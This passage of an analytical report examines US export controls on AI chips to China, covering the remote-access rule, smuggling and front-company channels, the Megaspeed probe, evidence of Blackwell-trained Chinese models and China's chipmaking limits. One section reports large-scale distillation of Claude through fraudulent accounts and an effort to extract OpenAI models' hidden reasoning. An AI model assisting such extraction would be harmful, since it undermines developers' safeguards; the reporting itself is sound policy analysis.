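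This means overseas data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers, and be able to show suppliers that they checked, even if they never dealt with an American exporter. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls a refusal to provide this information a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule more strictly, saying BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Under either reading, a data centre that keeps its customers' identities secret will struggle to buy chips.

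Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a significant scale had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS promised to consider applications case by case. It exempted systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. A Chinese shopping app can therefore keep using rented chips to rank its products. According to A&O Shearman, the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, such as a chatbot.

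The other main change was to require a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considered these countries more likely than most to let chips pass to forbidden users, and warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month what they shipped, how much and to whom.

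The exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement. WilmerHale says the remote-access control has no exception for data centres that American companies run. An American cloud company can ship chips to its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one if it will rent Chinese companies more than the 12 million limit there. The exemption may not last, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that Trump has talked of restricting American companies' data centres abroad.

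BIS used the same rule to tighten the checks on foundries from January 2025. If a chip designer is in China, one of the five countries or certain others, a foundry can no longer rely on some of the technical assurances that used to be enough. The designer will usually need BIS's approval. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt business for Israeli designers that are not already approved.

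### Can BIS regulate rented chips?

BIS may have gone further than the law allows. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over exports, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would explicitly give it power over such rentals. Its support for the bill casts doubt on whether it already had that power.

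BIS also claims that some rental deals were illegal before November 2026. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS now says this always included chips in other countries if a Chinese company bought them or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim as a retroactive ban on all such services. That overstates the claim, which would not cover a data centre that rented a small share of its capacity to Chinese companies. It could cover a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer, though, and that centre's owners might reasonably have relied on BIS's older advice.

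Congress could settle the question of authority. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the House had passed a remote-access bill but the Senate had not. Other Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China and ask the Commerce Department to track where chips end up. A further proposal would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on supplies to Chinese chipmakers. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS is taking comments on its own rule until 19 January and could still revise it.

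## How does restricted computing power still reach Chinese companies?

Chinese companies get restricted computing power mainly by renting it in other countries and by buying smuggled chips. They have also relied on chips they bought before a ban took effect, and on chips that foreign factories made for customers who hid where the chips were going. Researchers compare these channels in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of calculations a second:

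| Channel | H100 equivalents | Period | Lawful under American rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 chips bought before the licence requirement | About 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Yes |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 | No |
| Chips made abroad for front companies | No comparable estimate | | No |
| Remote access | 1 to 1.2 million | 2026 | Mostly, until 19 November 2026 |

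The H20 and smuggling figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The range for remote access combines estimates by ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The rows cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

### Chips bought before a ban

DeepSeek benefited most visibly from buying chips early. Its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, had 1,000 GPUs by 2019 and then built two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips at the time, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. When Alibaba and ByteDance began moving their training abroad in 2025, DeepSeek had enough chips to keep training in China, according to Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

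Only the H20 stockpile has a published size. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, at about $82,000 per H100 equivalent. The H100s in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases sold for about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers of the H20 therefore paid over three times as much for the same calculating speed, although they also got faster memory.

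Chinese companies can still legally buy weaker chips. They bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, but these cards are mostly useful for simpler work.

### Smuggling through third countries

Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a country that can import them, then send them on to China. Epoch AI estimated the volume in two ways. It first added up the chips alleged to have been smuggled in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.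 Epoch AI combined the two results into its estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of all China's computing power at the time.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the smuggled chips, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest similar rates. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged 282,000.

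Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk analyst later started from the CNAS figure and estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents in total. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

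Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but two countries' trade figures also often disagree for innocent reasons.

American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations by November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them to brokers for shipment to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI treated the full scheme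 as alleged, not proven.

In a smaller case, a network around a Houston company allegedly tried to send China at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", according to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. The company's owner pleaded guilty, and the authorities detained two other men. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal. In another case, people used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers so that nobody would miss the real ones, according to an indictment described in wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*.

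Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, contradicted him.

Smuggling has not satisfied Chinese demand. In late 2026, a rack of B300s, a type of Blackwell chip, cost about $600,000 outside China and reportedly $2.8 million inside it. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites industry insiders who said that China had built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but that these were far from enough for training.

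### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 in its database, but its model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

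Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia staff have inspected them.

The US Commerce and Justice departments gave their account of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges.

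Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations". It suspects that servers declared as going to Malaysia may have gone on elsewhere, according to the Associated Press. Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips from its territory.

American officials disagree about whether Commerce acted quickly enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Maria Cantwell both said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list. Nvidia replied that Commerce had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. As of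 mid-November 2026, Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

### Chips made abroad for front companies

A Chinese company that can't order chips from a foreign foundry may get another company to order them. In the best-known case, analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in October 2024 and found a processor made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made a matching processor for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

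Outside estimates suggest two to three million processors reached Huawei this way. Its later 910C chip combines two of them and, on paper, is about four-fifths as fast as an H100. If Huawei could get enough memory and lost few processors in packaging, this scheme may have supplied as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 and tightened the checks that foundries must make on their customers.

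Chinese designers also order chips openly from foreign factories. According to Tom's Hardware, these factories were making about one million of the 3.5 million AI chips that Chinese suppliers expected to deliver in 2026. The orders could be lawful if the chips stayed below the American limits. After BIS tightened the checks again in November 2026, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The foundries' checks may now show how many of the orders had a hidden customer.

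### Renting chips abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In a typical lease, a non-Chinese operator buys the chips and runs the data centre. The Chinese company's engineers send their data and code there over the internet and get back a trained model. The chips never enter China, so the company doesn't have to smuggle them in.

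The US government may have had reasons to tolerate this access. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that it let the government monitor Chinese companies, kept customers for American suppliers, and left something to restrict later.

The IFP estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying figures:

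| | Remote access, H100 equivalents | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

The "quarter" is therefore rounded up slightly. The IFP's totals include Chinese-made, lawfully imported, smuggled and rented chips. The IFP made its forecast before BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, so the 2027 figure is a guess at what would have happened without that rule.

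ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power, or roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Their share of the computing power that Chinese companies could use to train frontier models is higher, at a third, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share of all China's computing power at more than a third. It has since changed its model, which shows how uncertain the estimates are.

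Researchers can identify large data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, but often have to infer who the tenants are. About 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Chinese companies may also rent smaller amounts from many other providers. About 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent commercially, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. China could not have rented more than that, and probably rented far less.

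ByteDance and Alibaba applied for permission to install 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned the applications without a decision. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that Chinese firms were already exploring data centres in the United States and Europe as a way round the new rule. The firms would use them through local companies with no obvious ties to China. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States.

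### Were recent Chinese models trained on Blackwell chips?

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small non-profit called Unemployment Labs, published evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. He examined six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released them since April 2026.

Before training, a model's weights are random numbers. Software generates them from a starting value called a seed, and a GPU divides the work among many parallel workers. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The first worker's numbers go into positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, but into positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 do. The arrangement therefore depends on how many processing units the GPU has, which differs between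 Blackwell chips and the older Hopper generation that includes the H100.

Training leaves some original numbers unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce these unchanged numbers, then tested the results on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of numbers he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 could not. For the older DeepSeek-V3, only the H100 matched. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

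This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting weights on a Blackwell chip. For the other five models, a specially configured AMD chip could have produced the same pattern. DePue thinks this very unlikely, and the United States restricts that chip too. Outsiders have checked only some of the work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the public code initially lacked data for two of the six models and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

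The evidence doesn't prove that the models were also trained on Blackwells. A developer could create the starting weights on one kind of chip and train on another, though it would have little reason to. The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the study as stating that its findings do not establish "whether export controls were violated". The companies could have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones.

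The White House says Moonshot used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, cited American intelligence for the claim that Moonshot used barred chips. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

DePue's group also estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but said it was not confident in these numbers. The 12,000 chips equal about 27,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. If the group's numbers are roughly right, either smuggling or renting could easily have supplied the chips, and controls can stop most of the leakage and still leave enough to train a few large models. However, Kimi K3's 4,500 chips would have been over 13 times the limit that BIS set for rented computing power in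 November 2026.

### How knowledge gets through

Chinese developers get much of what they know about AI lawfully, from published research and American open-weight models they can download. Most also publish their own code and weights, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) says this helps China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. They depend less than they once did on hiring people back from America. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

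Some knowledge is stolen. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was involved with Chinese technology firms. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the finished model but would still need chips to run it for many users.

American laboratories complain most about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. Laboratories find this hard to prevent because each question may look like one from an ordinary customer.

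In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had traced the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other technical records. By its count, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, so the use of Claude would explain much less of DeepSeek's progress than of MiniMax's. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts by several developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

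Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The Chinese government has also rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. Outsiders can't easily check the accusations because the laboratories making them hold the account records, and those laboratories compete with the companies they accuse. Still, a developer can deny that distillation explains its progress without denying that it used some.

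It is harder to establish how much distillation helps than whether it happens. Anthropic has claimed that Chinese laboratories got close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. The IFP calculated that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts this roughly in half. The actual lead is about six and a half months. If the IFP attributed all of the difference to distillation, it probably overstated the effect, because better algorithms and openly published research would also reduce the lead.

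Distillation also doesn't remove the need for chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that it mainly helps with post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. Developers first have to build the model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes far more computing power.

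## Can China make the chips it cannot buy?

China designs capable AI chips and makes many of them at home, but far fewer than it wants. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, is likely to produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American companies do. Chinese factories have to make advanced processors on older machines, and they have barely begun to make high-bandwidth memory. Chinese chips are still taking over the home market, largely because Nvidia's lawful shipments have almost stopped.

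### The chips Chinese companies design

Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* in Tom's Hardware. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, shipped 265,000, and the specialist designer Cambricon shipped 116,000. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 in 2026.

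In 2018 foreign chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese-designed ones, but by 2025 Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. However, many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and is slower at full precision. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that it takes 4.5 to 5.1 chips of the 950 series to match one Nvidia Blackwell at that precision, compared with about three 910Cs. The 950 does support faster 8-bit calculations.

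Huawei does not plan to sell a chip that beats Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, according to the market research company TrendForce. Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* reports that the 960 should do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000, almost the same as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

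### Printing fine patterns without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nanometres. A DUV machine can't print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure, but the processors SMIC makes for Huawei need lines about half that distance apart.

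SMIC gets round this by splitting the pattern, a technique called multi-patterning. It prints every second line and etches it into the wafer, then coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The finest layers can need four such rounds. This is expensive because each round ties up machines that could be working on another wafer and adds to the risk that a speck of dust or a slight misalignment will ruin the chip. Each round has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If multi-patterning adds 30 steps and 99 per cent of the chips survive each one, only 74 per cent survive all 30 (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

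The share of chips that work, called the yield, also depends on size, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. The 910C contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 contains two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the processors smaller to improve the yield at SMIC. If half of the larger processors worked, about 66 per cent of the smaller ones would work at the same density of defects.

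China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. SMIC has begun testing the first Chinese-made DUV machine of the advanced kind it needs, according to Chan. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

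Chan said in April 2026 that commercial use was probably still years away. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged in late 2026 that Chinese chipmakers still had to rely on DUV. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use its EUV machines for mass production until about 2019. China may be faster because it knows the method works and can study ASML's design, but a machine that produces the right light is still far from one that can print thousands of wafers a month.

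### Memory, packaging and software

High-bandwidth memory is harder to make than ordinary memory because manufacturers have to stack thin memory chips and join them with thousands of vertical connections. A single bad layer can spoil the stack. If each of eight layers had an 82 per cent chance of being good, only about a fifth of the stacks would work.

CXMT, China's leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, has started producing HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Huawei's need for this memory is also growing. The version of its Ascend 950 chip due at the end of 2026 has 144 gigabytes, and the 960 should have up to 288. If Huawei doubled its chip output while switching to the 960, it would need up to four times as much memory.

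Another company or factory then has to mount the processors and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A mistake in this step, called advanced packaging, can waste working parts. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists packaging, processor manufacturing and HBM as technologies that China still has severely limited access to.

Software is less of an obstacle than it was. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so moving to a Huawei chip can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Huawei offers its own system, CANN, and has made the 950 more compatible with CUDA code. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Global Times' *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei* claims that this code brings the chips' performance up to the world's best, but the Chinese state owns the newspaper and the claim needs independent tests.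 The claim also covers only running models, while Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training them, according to Tech Buzz China.

### From one wafer to total computing power

A calculation for the Ascend 950 shows how these limits combine. About 143 pieces of silicon of 400 square millimetres fit on a standard wafer. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese yields to improve to around 50 per cent, according to Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*. Each 950 needs two working processors, so one wafer gives:

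143 × 50% ÷ 2 ≈ 36 chips

Converting these chips into H100 equivalents requires comparing their processing speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* says the 950PR, the version already on sale, is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, which would make it about 42 per cent as fast as an H100. The article also places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but that can't be right for processing speed because those two are equally fast. Tech Buzz China's comparison with Blackwell gives 45 to 50 per cent of the H100's speed. At 45 per cent, a wafer provides about 16 H100 equivalents.

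Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026:

750,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 21,000 wafers, or about 1,700 a month

750,000 × 0.45 ≈ 340,000 H100 equivalents

The Institute for Progress estimates American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300 equivalents, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute. That is about 16 million H100 equivalents, so Huawei's 950PRs would total about 2 per cent of American production.

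China's output of advanced wafers is surprisingly small. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC alone could process 60,000 a month in 2026, and describes this estimate as conservative. Morgan Stanley's figure for the whole country in 2027 is only 20,000 a month. Chan cites a Chinese target of raising output from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year, but he probably means a month, because Morgan Stanley counted 8,000 a month, or 96,000 a year, in 2023.

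Analysts disagree about which step holds China back, and much of the disagreement comes from these estimates. Chan and the Berlin think tank MERICS blame manufacturing capacity, and MERICS points out that all Chinese designers depend on SMIC. SemiAnalysis thinks China can make enough processors, which would leave memory as the main obstacle. Chinese factories were due to make about 2.5 million AI chips for all designers in 2026. If each chip used as much silicon as a 950, this would take about 5,800 wafers a month at a yield of 50 per cent and nearly 12,000 at 25 per cent. At the lower yield, SMIC would be short of wafers for phones and other products by Morgan Stanley's estimate, but would have plenty by SemiAnalysis's.

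CXMT's problems make memory the more likely limit for Huawei, but China could be short of both. In November 2026, buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*.

### How Chinese output compares with Nvidia's

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's total computing power, using deliberately generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei would make:

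| Year | Huawei chips assumed by the Council | Share of Nvidia's computing power | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% | 812,000 shipped; an earlier estimate was 200,000 to 300,000 |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% | 572,000 shipped in the first half; the Institute for Progress expects 1–2% of American output |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% | |

The Council described its 2025 assumption as twice the highest public estimate, yet the later count of shipments was slightly higher still. That public estimate, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* attributes to SemiAnalysis, covered only high-end chips. The shipment count probably includes weaker cards, and some of the chips contained processors from TSMC, so the count doesn't prove that Chinese factories made twice as many chips as experts had thought.

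Huawei is shipping fewer chips in 2026 than the Council assumed. If it ships as many in the second half as in the first, it will reach 1.1 million for the year. Scaling down the Council's 4 per cent estimate in proportion gives a little over 2 per cent, close to the upper end of the Institute for Progress's range. The two estimates therefore differ mostly because they assume different numbers of chips, and partly because the Institute's American total includes companies other than Nvidia.

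In the Council's forecast, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share falls by more than half. This requires Nvidia's computing output to grow at least twelvefold, assuming Huawei's chips get no weaker. Nvidia would have to sell many more chips and make each one much faster. Feith expects Nvidia's chips to improve that much, widening their lead over Huawei's best chip from between five and eight times to as much as 17 times by 2027. The 2 per cent forecast therefore depends as much on Nvidia keeping to its plans as on what SMIC and CXMT can do.

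### Where the 90 per cent forecast comes from

The claim that Chinese suppliers could meet up to 90 per cent of the country's demand for AI chips by 2028 comes from the Swiss bank UBS. In a report of 24 November 2026, the bank forecast that Chinese companies' share of the domestic market would reach 83 per cent in 2027 and 88 per cent in 2028, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. Hindustan Times rounded the 2028 figure up to "nearly 90%".

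Market share measures the chips companies buy, not the chips they want. If Chinese companies wanted ten million chips and could get only one million, 900,000 of them Chinese, local suppliers would have 90 per cent of the market but meet only 9 per cent of demand. Market share also counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. And foreign factories were making over a quarter of the chips due from Chinese suppliers in 2026.

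TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers' share of high-end chip sales in China to rise from 45 per cent in 2025 to nearly 90 per cent in 2026, and their shipments to rise by 83 per cent. These figures imply that the total number of high-end chips sold in China would fall by about 8 per cent, so much of the gain in share would come from falling sales of foreign chips.

The investment bank Bernstein forecasts that Chinese supply will catch up with demand by 2028. Aigazine's *China AI Chip Market* reports its estimates as $39 billion of Chinese output in a $69 billion market in 2027, and $91 billion in an $88 billion market in 2028. Output would have to more than double in a year, which is hard to reconcile with SMIC's slow expansion and CXMT's low yields. Morgan Stanley more cautiously expects China to be 70 per cent self-sufficient at the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *Chinese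 AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*.

### Larger clusters and more efficient models

A company that can't buy the best chips can connect a larger number of weaker ones. Chris McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power is what counts, meaning the quality of the chips multiplied by their quantity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. About three of these match one Nvidia Blackwell, so the system can do the work of roughly 125 Blackwells, while Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, contains 72. But Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and China is short of chips. It also costs about $8 million, which smaller developers can't afford.

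Huawei's clusters use more electricity than American ones for the same work, but China can supply it. The country added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and in four years it has built new capacity equal to the entire American grid's. About 80 per cent of the 2025 addition was solar and wind, which rarely run at full capacity, but the supply is still far more than Chinese AI chips could use. Cheap power makes the chips' inefficiency tolerable, but it does not help China get more of them.

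Developers can also make models that need less computing. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. A model that has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion at a time does about a twentieth of the calculation of an ordinary model of the same size, but it still needs memory for all its parameters. DeepSeek and Moonshot have therefore also redesigned the part of the model that keeps track of long texts to use less calculation and memory.

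Another method, quantisation, stores the model's numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits for each number instead of 16 cuts the memory needed to store them by three-quarters, which is especially useful to companies that can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Alibaba and Moonshot use 4-bit models, although researchers have found that very low precision makes models worse.

These methods give Chinese developers more from each chip, but American developers are working on the same techniques and can read what Chinese developers publish. If both sides halve the computing power they need for a given model, the side with more chips can still train and run more models. Efficiency narrows the gap only where Chinese developers find a technique that their rivals don't copy, or where extra computing power no longer helps.

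### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, according to Chan, and 55 per cent in 2025. Many Chinese customers would still prefer Nvidia's chips, but when they can't get them, they buy Chinese ones, and their engineers find and fix the faults in Chinese software. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* reports that SMIC's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 more than doubled from a year earlier, and credits the controls with speeding up China's drive for independence. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the latest restrictions gave the country "a window period to grow ourselves".

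The opposing argument is that Beijing would have built its own chip industry anyway. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was founded in 2000, and in 2014 Beijing set out a plan to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026, Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong. It has also ordered technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia, and a planned data-centre programme worth two trillion yuan ($295 billion) is to get at least 80 per cent of its technology from local suppliers. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites industry insiders who say the move to Chinese chips had been building for years.

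Beijing's behaviour in 2026 shows that it now wants a protected market, but not that it would have created one without the controls. Chan thinks measures by two American administrations changed its priorities. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China, and the Biden administration added more controls in 2022 and 2023. The timing supports him, because Beijing let Nvidia dominate for the eight years between its 2014 plan and the American restrictions on AI chips. The controls probably brought forward the date when China buys mostly its own chips.

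The export controls have also made China's chips worse and scarcer. A ban on selling chips gives Chinese manufacturers customers, but a ban on selling chipmaking machines limits what they can supply. Huawei, for example, had to design the Ascend 950 around what SMIC can make. Chan accepts that the controls have slowed China's AI in the near term but argues that they may speed up its chip industry later. The slowdown is already visible in waiting lists and low yields. Faster progress later depends on Chinese companies replacing foreign lithography machines and memory, which they have not yet done at scale.

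## Has Chinese AI fallen behind because of the controls?

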